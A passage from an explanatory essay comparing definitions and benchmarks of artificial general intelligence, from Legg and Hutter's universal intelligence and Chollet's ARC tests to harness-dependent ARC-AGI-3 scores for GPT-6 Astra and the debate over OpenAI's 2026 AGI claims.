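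The result also depends on how finely the test divides abilities. GPT-5 got 60% for auditory processing because it recognised speech perfectly and spoke fairly well, but scored zero on rhythm, musical judgment and telling the sounds within words apart. When Fourati applies the geometric mean to these smaller abilities, GPT-5's auditory score drops to nearly zero, almost the same as a model that can't hear would get.

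Fourati points out that his overall scores are close to the models' scores on some difficult reasoning tests. He gives GPT-4 7%, for example, and it got roughly 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard. This is weak support for his scores, because a percentage on one test has no fixed relation to a percentage on another, and the test's designers could have produced a different figure by choosing easier questions. Hendrycks and colleagues agree that a total can hide a serious weakness, and recommend reporting the whole capability profile alongside it. That is probably the best solution, since anyone who wants a stricter average can calculate it from the profile.

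### Google DeepMind's comparison with people

Hendrycks and colleagues decided for themselves what a well-educated adult can do, whereas Burnell and colleagues want to find out by testing people. They criticise earlier measures of progress toward AGI for covering too little of human thinking and lacking good human comparisons.

Burnell and colleagues' framework has ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and self-control. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, require using several of these together. They leave speed off the list because a machine's speed depends partly on its hardware and network connection, but they would still measure it separately.

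The human volunteers would be a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. They would do the same tasks as the AI system, with the same instructions and tools. Researchers would then calculate the percentage of volunteers the system beats in each faculty. A system below the human median in any faculty would have a significant weakness. A system above the median in all ten faculties would, according to Burnell and colleagues, match the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample.

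That last description understates the system's ability, because the system wouldn't beat the same half of people in every faculty. Suppose people's scores in each faculty follow a bell curve, and each pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5, which is close to the average for human mental tests. Only one person in eleven would then be above the median in all ten faculties. Everyone else would have at least one weakness that would count as significant in a machine. Passing this test therefore requires a machine to be more evenly capable than most people, so a machine that fails may still be as general as most of us.

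Burnell and colleagues publish three profiles of hypothetical systems, which don't show how close any real model is to AGI. They say that good tests are scarce for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition, and that many of the best existing tests are public, so models may have trained on the questions. Google DeepMind is working with academic researchers on private tests.

### The claim that AGI is already here

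Some researchers think today's models are already broad enough to count as AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, 2023) rests mainly on the premise that generality is the essential property of AGI, and that a general system can still make mistakes. It argues that the leading models of 2023 could already discuss almost any topic, do many kinds of task, work with images as well as text, use dozens of languages, and learn a new task from instructions or a few examples.

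"Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here" gives most weight to learning from instructions. Engineers train a narrow system for one or more tasks chosen in advance, but a user can ask a language model to do a task its developers never thought of. The essay considers language models general despite their many errors, and compares them to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow, unreliable and short of memory but is now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer.

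Morris and colleagues reply that breadth has to come with performance, so a model that can attempt mathematics but often gets it wrong shouldn't get full credit for it. *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (Marcus, 2023) also rejected the claim. Marcus's own definition requires resourcefulness and reliability at least comparable to a human's. The ENIAC comparison doesn't settle this, because ENIAC is famous for being programmable, whereas most people who talk about AGI also want it to be good at things.

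In the *Nature* comment article *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) set a higher standard and still conclude that AGI has arrived. The four authors work in philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science at the University of California San Diego. According to Johnson's account of the article for the university, they require both breadth across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and strong performance within them.

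The argument starts from the individual human. We call people generally intelligent although nobody is perfect, nobody can do everything, and very few make revolutionary discoveries. Chen and colleagues conclude that we can't demand these things of a machine. They also see no reason why a general intelligence should work like a human brain or have a body. The physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and nobody doubted his intelligence.

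Chen and colleagues then judge models by increasingly demanding kinds of evidence, which they think is how we judge people. The lowest tier is basic literacy and ordinary conversation. In one experiment, people who chatted by text with GPT-4.5 took it for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did with actual humans. The next tier includes gold medals at olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. Chen and colleagues think current models have passed both tiers. Models have not yet reached the top tier, revolutionary science, but Chen and colleagues don't think general intelligence requires it.

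Comparing machines with individual people helps correct standards that no person meets, such as being competent at most skilled tasks or above the median in all ten faculties. But it also invites comparison on things nearly everyone can do, such as remembering next week what a colleague explained today. Chen and colleagues complain that industry leaders ask models for "instant learning", which we don't expect of people. Ordinary, slow learning is a more reasonable demand, and GPT-5's score of zero for memory storage suggests that at least one leading model of 2025 didn't meet it.

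In *AI and the human mind*, a reply in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) objects instead that the known mechanism by which language models generate text is enough to explain their behaviour, so we don't need to infer understanding or intelligence. To establish AGI, he would want evidence of behaviour that this mechanism can't fully explain.

No machine could meet this demand, because a complete account of how a machine works would explain everything it does. If the same rule applied to people, a complete science of the brain would show that they weren't intelligent either. Knowing that a model predicts tokens doesn't explain how it solves a particular geometry problem. Leon Bergen, one of Chen's co-authors, says researchers lack a detailed account of how models' abilities emerged. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig would answer that if a system can pass a good test without being intelligent, we should improve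 the test rather than add a rule about how the system must work.

### Whether human tests measure the same thing in machines

That answer depends on having tests that work for machines. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig themselves warn that exam results mean less for a model than for a person. When someone passes a law exam, we assume, usually correctly, that they can also handle many related questions and tasks that weren't on it. But developers may train a model on exactly the kinds of question in the exam, so it can pass without being fit to practise law.

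This is a problem for Chen and colleagues' second tier. A person's olympiad medal is good evidence of wide ability because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and because students have time to practise only a tiny fraction of what a model can. A model's medal is good evidence that it can solve olympiad problems, but other abilities, such as planning a wedding, need separate tests.

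Even without training on similar questions, a test can measure different abilities in a model than in a person. People can hold only a few digits in mind, so the length of the list they can repeat helps psychologists assess their working memory. A language model can look back at the digits in its context window. A spelling question tests whether a child can decode words, but a model receives text as tokens that may each cover several letters, so the same question partly tests how the software splits up words. Burnell and colleagues give the example of a history question, which measures how well a system searches instead of what it remembers if the system can search the internet.

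The list of abilities may have gaps. Psychologists built the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory from differences between people, so an ability that nearly everyone has to the same degree would hardly show up in it. A machine could lack such an ability and still get full marks on every test inspired by the theory.

Human tests can still be useful for machines. Rewording questions and using new ones, as Hendrycks and colleagues advise, deals with the simplest kind of memorisation. Researchers could also check whether a machine's score in, say, planning predicts how well it carries out long projects, as a person's score might. Burnell and colleagues say this work still needs to be done for each of the faculties they list. Models' scores on different benchmarks are strongly correlated, which is encouraging, but this mostly shows that scores on one test predict scores on another, and developers prepare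 their models for many of these tests.

The objection is also weaker against low scores than against high ones. A model may get full marks for mathematics because it was trained on thousands of similar problems, so we can't be sure how it would handle a new kind. But if it fails to identify the higher of two notes, it can't do that task, whatever psychologists designed the test to measure, provided it received the sound properly and understood the question.

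## AGI defined by the ability to learn new tasks

Developers can train a model for almost any test they know about, so a high score may be a poor guide to how the model would handle something new. Some researchers therefore define intelligence, or AGI, by how well a system learns tasks that nobody prepared it for. As early as 2007, Pennachin and Goertzel wrote about systems that learn to solve new problems. To measure this ability, researchers have to decide which new tasks to use and what counts as learning them.

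### Universal intelligence

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives the most general definition of this kind. It starts from the informal idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in many environments. An agent is anything that acts, such as a person or a program. An environment is anything that responds to each action with an observation and a reward, which is a number showing how well the agent is doing. In one of the paper's examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads up, and keeps the coins if it is right. Almost any game, exam or job fits this pattern.

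The universal intelligence of an agent *π* is

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*),

where the sum runs over every environment *μ* that a computer program could describe and that never pays out more than 1 in total reward. *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. *K*(*μ*) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

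The weights can't all be equal, because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because they want to reward agents for preferring simple explanations. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 will expect 10 next, although the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits the first four numbers and gives 58. An agent that expects 10 will do better on average if simple environments count for more. The unequal weights also avoid the no-free-lunch result, which holds only when every problem counts equally.

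Suppose there are only two environments. In the first, which Legg and Hutter describe, the agent has two buttons and earns a reward whenever it presses a different one from last time. The second is chess. Say their shortest descriptions take 3 bits and 10 bits (real ones would be much longer), so their weights are 1/8 and 1/1,024. A chess computer that wins every game but always presses the same button scores

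0 × 1/8 + 1 × 1/1,024 ≈ 0.001.

A simple program that can't play chess, but soon notices the pattern in the buttons and collects 80% of the reward, scores

0.8 × 1/8 + 0 × 1/1,024 = 0.1.

By this measure, the simple program is about a hundred times as intelligent. Legg and Hutter accept this kind of result, and rank IBM's chess computer Deep Blue below a program that just keeps statistics on which actions brought rewards. But an agent that was perfect at the buttons would score 0.125, and learning to play perfect chess as well would raise its score only to 0.126. Learning to run a hospital would also add very little. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this use of the preference for simplicity, and it is hard to see why a task should matter less because it takes longer to describe.

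The weights also depend on the programming language. Legg and Hutter point out that changing the language changes the length of any description by at most a fixed amount, which is small for reasonable languages. In the toy case, though, the ranking depends on a difference of seven bits, so a language with the rules of chess built in could reverse it.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because that requires finding the shortest program for each environment. To confirm that a program is the shortest, we would have to run every shorter one and see whether it gives the same result. Some of those programs never stop, and no general method can identify all of them, so we usually can't rule out a shorter program. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, tried to turn the definition into a practical test, but could only approximate the score.

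Goldfeder and colleagues, who proposed superhuman adaptable intelligence, reject the definition as unfeasible because no finite system could be good at everything computable. This would be a serious problem if the definition set a pass mark, but the definition works better as a scale, on which a finite system gets a finite score.

A bigger weakness of the formula as a measure of learning is that it counts reward regardless of how the agent earns it. Legg and Hutter say that dealing with a hard problem immediately reflects experience, not intelligence. But an agent with the winning strategy for each of the thousand simplest environments built in would score very well without learning anything.

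### Skill that money can buy

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) tries to remove this advantage. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argues that skill at a task is weak evidence of a machine's intelligence, because its makers can produce as much skill as they like with built-in knowledge or training data. Nobody is born knowing chess, so we can infer that a person who plays well is good at learning, and probably at learning other things too. We can't infer the same about a program, because its skill may come from the intelligence of its programmers.

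He therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, over some range of tasks. The definition takes into account what the system knew at the start (its priors), how much practice it had (its experience), and how different the task is from anything it has met (the generalisation difficulty). In simplified form, intelligence is the average over tasks of

skill reached × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience).

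Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same level at a new card game, but one needs 50 practice games and the other needs 5 million. The first is far more intelligent by this measure. Chollet's full version uses the same mathematics of program length as Legg and Hutter's, so nobody can calculate it exactly either.

Under this definition, developers make little progress towards AGI by concentrating on valuable work. Training a model in thousands of programming environments makes it a better programmer, but also adds to its experience. The training brings the model closer to AGI in Chollet's sense only if it makes the model quicker at learning something else.

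*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that intelligence is only efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is one sign of it. An experienced doctor may be slow to learn a new computer system but brilliant at diagnosis, and most people would call her intelligent because of the diagnoses. Legg and Hutter similarly ask whether a young child, who learns fast but knows little, is as intelligent as an adult. Chollet's definition favours the child. This may be the right choice for AGI, since a company that wants a system for unforeseen work needs one that can learn it.

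### Three versions of one test

Chollet published a test along with his definition. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit he co-founded, now runs the test and has replaced it twice. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

Each task in ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark from 2019, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The second grid in each pair comes from applying a hidden rule to the first, such as filling every closed shape with yellow. The test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The tasks require only ideas that people acquire very early, such as that objects persist and that one thing can be inside another. Each task has its own rule, so memorising old answers doesn't help. People take about 30 seconds per task, and two people who tried the private tasks scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

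ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, uses the same kind of grids but harder rules. A task may require several steps, or a shape may act as a symbol that determines what happens to other shapes. People averaged 60% and took about five minutes per task, while OpenAI's o3 model scored about 4%, according to The Decoder.

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, is a set of small video games described in the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to experiment, work out what counts as winning, and then plan how to win. The first level is easy enough to serve as a lesson, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers avoided letters, numbers, pictures of real objects and conventions such as green for "go".

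| Version | Launch | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | About 20% (2020) | 87.5% (December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | About 4% (March 2025) | 84.6% (February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% or 99.9% (September 2026) |

The winner of the 2020 competition searched huge numbers of combinations of hand-written rules. By 2024, the best competition entry had reached 53.5% with test-time training, in which a model adjusts its parameters during the test. OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, reached 87.5% when allowed to use a great deal of computing power. On ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize reported 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, at $2.20 per task. A system from the start-up Poetiq, which repeatedly refined the answers of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored 54% at $30 per task. Two months later, Google's Gemini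 3 Deep Think scored 84.6%.

The first version of ARC lasted about five years, the second eleven months and the third about five months. Better models probably explain much of this, but developers also tried harder. The 2020 competition offered $20,000 in prizes, and the 2024 competition offered more than $1 million. By the end of 2025, the four largest American developers were all reporting ARC results for their new models.

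### How ARC-AGI-3 scores efficiency

ARC-AGI-3 measures how many actions a player needs to finish a game it has never seen. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the AI system takes *a*, its score for that level is

(*h*/*a*)²,

and zero if it doesn't finish. Suppose the baseline is 10 actions. A system that takes 20 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 would get 1%. The square makes clumsy exploration expensive. A system could solve every level of every game in twice as many moves as people and still score only 25% overall, so a low score doesn't always mean that a system failed to work out the games.

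Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 out of 15, so a system that matches the baseline on the first four but fails the last gets 10/15, or 67%. Beating the baseline earns a little extra credit, which can offset slow play on other levels but not an unfinished level.

ARC Prize's statement that people can solve 100% of the games doesn't mean that an ordinary person would score 100%. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it if at least two of them finished every level. The baseline for a level is roughly the median among those who completed it, so it excludes everyone who got stuck. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games. A system that scores 50% may therefore be about as good as a typical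 person.

The measure counts only moves in the game. A system can run any amount of computation between moves, or test thousands of plans internally, without losing points. ARC Prize counts moves because they allow a direct comparison between people and machines, and because the count exposes systems that just try everything. But Chollet's definition also depends on a system's prior knowledge, which the number of moves doesn't measure.

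### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September 2026, ARC Prize reported that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. Both scores are from games that ARC Prize keeps private but has to send to the developer's servers when it tests a model.

The harnesses differ in what information the model keeps during a game. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps Astra's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and when the record gets too long, the adapter compresses it instead of relying on Astra's notes. OpenAI calls this compression "compaction" and uses it in its own products.

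OpenAI had complained about this in July. Its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on the private games, and OpenAI found that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and cut off the oldest part of a long history, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. When OpenAI changed both settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
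|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the Provider Adapter, extra reasoning made almost no difference. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort and a good memory than with maximum effort and only its own notes. TNW also corrects a comparison that many outlets, including TNW itself, had made between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that harness, which is still a huge improvement.

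The Standard harness score is better for comparing models from different companies. ARC Prize also believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The Provider Adapter score seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, because the human players could remember their thoughts from one move to the next. The adapter also contains no advice about the games, unlike some harnesses that outside researchers built for ARC-AGI-3.

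With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Frontier models seem either to fail to understand a game or to understand it and then play about as efficiently as people, whereas ARC Prize had expected even a successful AI system to explore much more than a person. Astra also invented a compact notation for each game to record the positions of objects, what the controls did and its planned moves.

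The result looks less efficient on cost. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one finished. The higher cost doesn't make Astra a worse learner, but Astra would fail a definition that required it to learn as cheaply as a person, even if it met one based on the number of moves.

ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, and it said when it launched the test that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, and the same move in the same situation always has the same effect. A new employee may have to learn from people who disagree about the goal. ARC Prize is now considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI systems that improve themselves. EconoTimes was still reporting the same two scores on 28 October 2026, so they seem to be the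 latest for Astra.

### Whether a test of novelty survives training

Whether a task is new depends on what the system has already practised. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes how a developer could train a model for the earlier tests without seeing any of the private tasks. The model writes new grid puzzles in the same style, solves them, and checks its answers with a program. The developer then trains it on the reasoning that succeeded. After millions of rounds, almost every private puzzle would be similar to one the model had practised.

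ARC Prize believes something like this happened, whether or not developers intended it. Its evidence includes a test of Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, whose files represent colours by numbers, such as 3 for green and 6 for magenta. ARC Prize hadn't told the model this or mentioned ARC, but the model's reasoning used the right colours. This is good evidence that the model had seen ARC puzzles in training. But because the puzzles and discussions of them are all over the web, it doesn't show how many puzzles the model had practised or how much they raised its score.

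For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation released 25 games and kept 110 private, with rules that mostly differ from those of the public ones. To check for novelty, it treated two games as probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. These measures seem to have made it harder to prepare for the private games by studying the public ones. A harness from Duke University, whose makers had worked with a few of the public games, raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another. One entrant in the 2026 competition also told ARC Prize that results on the public games were a poor guide to results on the private ones.

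But the private games still have the same grid, controls and progression from easy levels to hard ones. A developer could invent a million other games in this format and train a model on them. The foundation tries to leave specially prepared systems off its official leaderboard, but it can't see what a company has trained its model on. We know that Astra learned unfamiliar games in very few moves, but not how much practice at learning such games it had already had. That practice should count against Astra under Chollet's definition.

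People don't start from zero either. The human testers had presumably played plenty of video games, and nobody adjusted their scores for that experience. Perhaps a system that had practised a million games and could then pick up any new one would deserve credit for a general skill. But it would be a mistake to treat that skill as evidence about its other abilities. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that tests like ARC may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. Creus Castanyer and colleagues' results support this, since the only clear benefit their small model got from practising games was on other puzzles.

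A well-known game would be an even worse test of the ability to learn new tasks. Several companies have shown their models playing Pokémon. But according to AI Engineer, Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, argues that the models' training data already covered the game, so nobody can separate what they learned while playing from what they learned in training.

Novelty can probably remain a standard for AGI, but no single test of it will last. Testers have to keep inventing kinds of task that developers haven't thought of, and each new kind seems to become outdated sooner. Ng's Turing-AGI Test deals with this by letting a judge choose a job in secret, but two systems may then face different jobs, which makes their results hard to compare.

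### Speed of adaptation

Goldfeder and colleagues also want to measure learning, but they don't want to call the result general. Their superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI) must be able to learn to exceed people at any human task, and to learn other tasks "that have utility". They would measure it by how fast it learns, and they prefer this to definitions based on what a system can do, since those require an ever-growing list of tests.

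A measure of learning speed also needs a list of tasks, because which system is faster can depend on the tasks chosen. Suppose system A learns a new office task in 2 days and a new manual task in 50, while system B takes 10 days for either. If 90% of the tasks on the list are office tasks, A takes 6.8 days on average and is faster than B. If only half are office tasks, A takes 26 days on average and is slower.

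Goldfeder and colleagues use utility to decide which tasks matter outside the human domain, but admit that they haven't defined it. They suggest it could mean economic value or the agreement of society, and say the choice makes little difference to their argument. But the choice greatly affects how we would measure utility. If it means economic value, we have to choose between wages, hours and kinds of task, as with OpenAI's Charter. If it means agreement, someone has to find out what society agrees on. The first half of the definition avoids utility by including every human task, which brings back the long list of tasks that the paper objects to.

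A measure of learning speed also needs a unit and a starting point. If the work can be split between computers, a company can halve the number of days a system takes to learn something by renting twice as many, without making the system any better at learning. Counting examples or attempts instead of days would avoid this. But a system that has practised similar tasks will still learn the next one faster, so a company can buy faster adaptation by paying for more practice, much as it can buy skill. Chollet's formula is meant to correct for this by dividing by priors and experience, but SAI's measure currently has no such correction.

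Goldfeder and colleagues say their definition is closest to Chollet's, but they reject his view that we should measure progress against human intelligence, because that could limit AI to human tasks. They have a point about tasks no person can do. But for all other tasks, their own definition requires a system to exceed humans, so testers would still need human scores to know when it had finished learning. They also set no time limit, so strictly a system could take a thousand years to learn a task and still qualify, as long as it ended up better at it than any human.

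### Learning that ends with the session

Playing a game does not change Astra's parameters. Everything it worked out about the game is in the text and hidden reasoning that the harness kept. If the harness deletes these, Astra has to work out the game from scratch the next time it plays. Whether this counts as acquiring a skill matters for any definition of AGI based on learning.

None of the measures above clearly requires an agent to retain what it learns over the long term. Legg and Hutter's agent can use its whole history within one environment, but it starts each environment with no history, so remembering the previous one does not improve its score. A single environment could span an entire career, however, and a good memory would help there. ARC-AGI-3 tests each player once per game, although it does reward memory from level to level. The gap between Astra's two scores shows how much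 memory matters even within a single game.

One reason to count temporary learning is that it solves new problems. Someone who needs a strange file converted once doesn't care whether the system can still do it tomorrow. Similarly, it would be odd to say that amnesia left Henry Molaison unable to handle anything new.

The argument against counting learning that is lost when a session ends is that many skills take longer to learn than any session lasts. A system that can learn an office's filing rules in ten minutes can reread them every morning with little trouble. But learning to judge which complaints are serious might take three months of dealing with customers, and a system that loses each day's lessons would never learn to do it.

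Developers have two main ways around the problem. The first is to save the system's notes and load them later. When ARC Prize let Astra run its own code, Astra wrote small programs for individual games, including a maze solver that it later extended with rules for combat and moving guards. A harness could save those programs for later use. The second is to train the model again on records of its work, which, unlike saving notes, changes its parameters. But if engineers have to choose the records, design the rewards and check the results, Chollet's objection applies, because part of the intelligence is theirs.

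It seems reasonable to count learning within a session as real learning, but to require that skills last for AGI in the foundation's sense. People still have the skills they learned a month ago, so a system that can't retain skills doesn't acquire them as efficiently as a human can, however well it plays the first time. A skill that the system keeps in its own notes should count as retained.

ARC Prize already has most of what it would need to test whether learning lasts. For each of its games, it estimates how many moves a person needs when first playing and the fewest moves needed by someone who fully understands the rules. The difference is roughly the number of moves spent learning how the game works. People and AI systems could play the same games again a month later, after playing others in between. The share of those extra moves they no longer needed would show how much of their learning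 had lasted.

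## Why the same system passes some definitions and fails others

GPT-6 Astra can work out an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than most people, but it can't do most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Whether it counts as AGI depends on the definition, and OpenAI's executives didn't commit to one when the company released Astra.

### What OpenAI claimed

At the press briefing on 3 September 2026, Greg Brockman said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra qualified (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He expected that in a few years people would date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying, "I think we're there." Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring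 AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract. Siegler reports that he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

OpenAI's written material was more careful about claiming AGI, but it still made broad claims about Astra's abilities. *Introducing GPT-6-Astra* calls the system "the most intelligent and aligned model in the world" and promises that it can do anything a user can do on a computer. Taken literally, this means Astra would meet most definitions of AGI limited to non-physical work. But according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, it scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests business workflows with many steps. Both Business Standard and Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) report that OpenAI made no official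 claim to have built AGI. Franzen's *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (2026), however, attributes the claim to the company, perhaps because its president made it at a company briefing.

Days before the launch, Sam Altman called AGI "a very poorly defined term" and at best an irrelevant marketing term, according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*. The Japanese site Ledge.ai reported on 30 August, in *OpenAIアルトマンCEO、年末までに「AGIと呼べる」内部システムを持つ見通し* (2026), that he expected OpenAI to have, by the end of the year, an internal system that could be called AGI. That seems to imply that he didn't yet count Astra as AGI, although Brockman did so four days later. In his launch post, Altman called Astra the best model in the world for computer use, professional work, science, coding and cybersecurity, according to Tech2.

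Journalists then matched Brockman's claim to different definitions. Franzen used the one in OpenAI's Charter, while Constantin used OpenAI's looser one, "generally smarter than humans". The launch material didn't show that Astra met the Charter definition. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* points out that neither the announcement nor the accompanying safety report included a score on GDPval, OpenAI's test of paid work. GDPval would have been more relevant to the Charter than the mathematics and hacking scores that OpenAI put first, though leaving it out doesn't show that Astra did badly.

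### How outsiders answered

Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, a major OpenAI partner, wrote that AGI had arrived with Astra. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive abilities. He was confident that someone could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't (*OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, 2026).

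Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected to the definitions, asking which humans a "generally smarter" system has to beat, at what, and with what tools and memory. She doesn't believe Astra has achieved AGI, because there is no stable definition to judge it by. The lack of a stable definition is a good reason to withhold judgment, but it supports neither a firm "no" nor Brockman's "yes".

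Two of the researchers who popularised the term AGI gave Musser other reasons for doubt. Joscha Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person, would have read far less, and would still learn and reason better. Ben Goertzel has used Astra and finds that it lacks a creative spark and does nothing he couldn't do himself, though it works faster. The second point is an odd objection to a claim of human-level intelligence, because a machine that could do everything Goertzel can do, and nothing else, would meet most definitions of AGI without being superintelligent.

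Other critics questioned the scores. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, two doctoral researchers at Stanford, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, noticed that OpenAI had changed several published figures after the launch. They suspected "benchmaxxing", or rerunning a test with slightly different prompts, harnesses or amounts of computing power until the score peaks. A draft given to journalists put Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score at 98.6%, and the published page put it at 99.9%. ARC Prize reported the same two scores for maximum and high reasoning effort, so OpenAI may have switched to the better of two genuine results. That would be a mild form of benchmaxxing, but the headline score is still for Astra at its best setting.

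### Astra under ten definitions

| Definition | What it requires | Evidence on Astra | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Breadth, including tasks nobody planned for | Works on law, mathematics, games and office software | Pass |
| Chen and colleagues | Breadth and strong performance, judged against an individual person | They had already passed earlier models | Presumably a pass |
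| Levels of AGI, "Competent" | The median skilled adult's level on most cognitive tasks | No known rating | Unmeasured |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Full marks in ten abilities | No known score | Unmeasured |
| Burnell and colleagues' profile | Above the human median in ten faculties | No known profile | Unmeasured |
| OpenAI's Charter | Outperforming humans at most valuable work, with high autonomy | 20.8% on the Remote Labor Index | Probably a fail |
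| OpenAI, "generally smarter than humans" | Not specified | None that would settle it | Undecidable as worded |
| Ng's Turing-AGI Test | Doing an unannounced job as well as a skilled person | No known trial | Unmeasured |
| ARC Prize | Learning any human skill as efficiently as people do | 62.7% or 99.9% on one family of games | Partial evidence |
| Superhuman adaptable intelligence | Learning to exceed people at every human task | No known measurement | Unmeasured |

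Earlier models had already met the two definitions that Astra meets, so meeting them doesn't show that AGI arrived with Astra.

Astra probably fails the Charter's definition because it would have to cover so much work. Physical tasks take up about a third of American working hours, and Astra can't do those by itself. To outperform people at work that fills half of all hours, it would need to beat them at roughly three-quarters of the rest. The Remote Labor Index leans towards design and video, so its 20.8% figure isn't a fair estimate of how much office work Astra can do, but no published result comes close to showing three-quarters.

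Astra would probably also score below 100% under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, under which GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories. In *Do we already have AGI?*, an essay written before Astra's release, Todd expected a newer model in a good harness to do better, especially on memory, but highly doubted it would reach 100%.

### The choices behind the verdicts

Much of the disagreement comes from six choices that a short definition leaves open.

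The definitions differ first in which people they compare the system with. Suppose there are 1,000 adults, 20 of whom are programmers. A system that programs better than all but the ten best programmers is at the 99th percentile of the adults but only at the 50th percentile of the programmers. Todd prefers to compare the system with specialists because employers hire them rather than people chosen at random. Walsh would compare it with an eight-year-old, a much weaker opponent, but he would let the child choose the task, which makes his test very hard to pass.

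People also disagree about which tasks count and how much. Astra's most impressive launch scores were on tasks where a computer can check success: 98% on very hard mathematics problems, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill. Johnson complains that the Charter's focus on economic value neglects care, ethical judgment and democratic reasoning. Anyone who gave those abilities half the weight would have almost no scores for that half.

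The way scores are combined can change the result even when everyone accepts the same tests. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, which consists of realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. The average is 57.8%. If the pass mark were 50%, Astra would pass on average but fail a rule that required 50% on every test. (None of these percentages compares Astra with a person.)

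Tools and memory matter for people as well as machines. One of Todd's readers pointed out that a mathematician with pencil and paper is far more capable than one without, and still more capable with mathematical software. Todd considers the argument that today's models are already intelligent enough for AGI and only lack the right harness. He answers that if nobody has built the harness, nobody has built AGI. This seems right, but it also means a harness that does exist should count, including the one that gave Astra its higher ARC-AGI-3 score.

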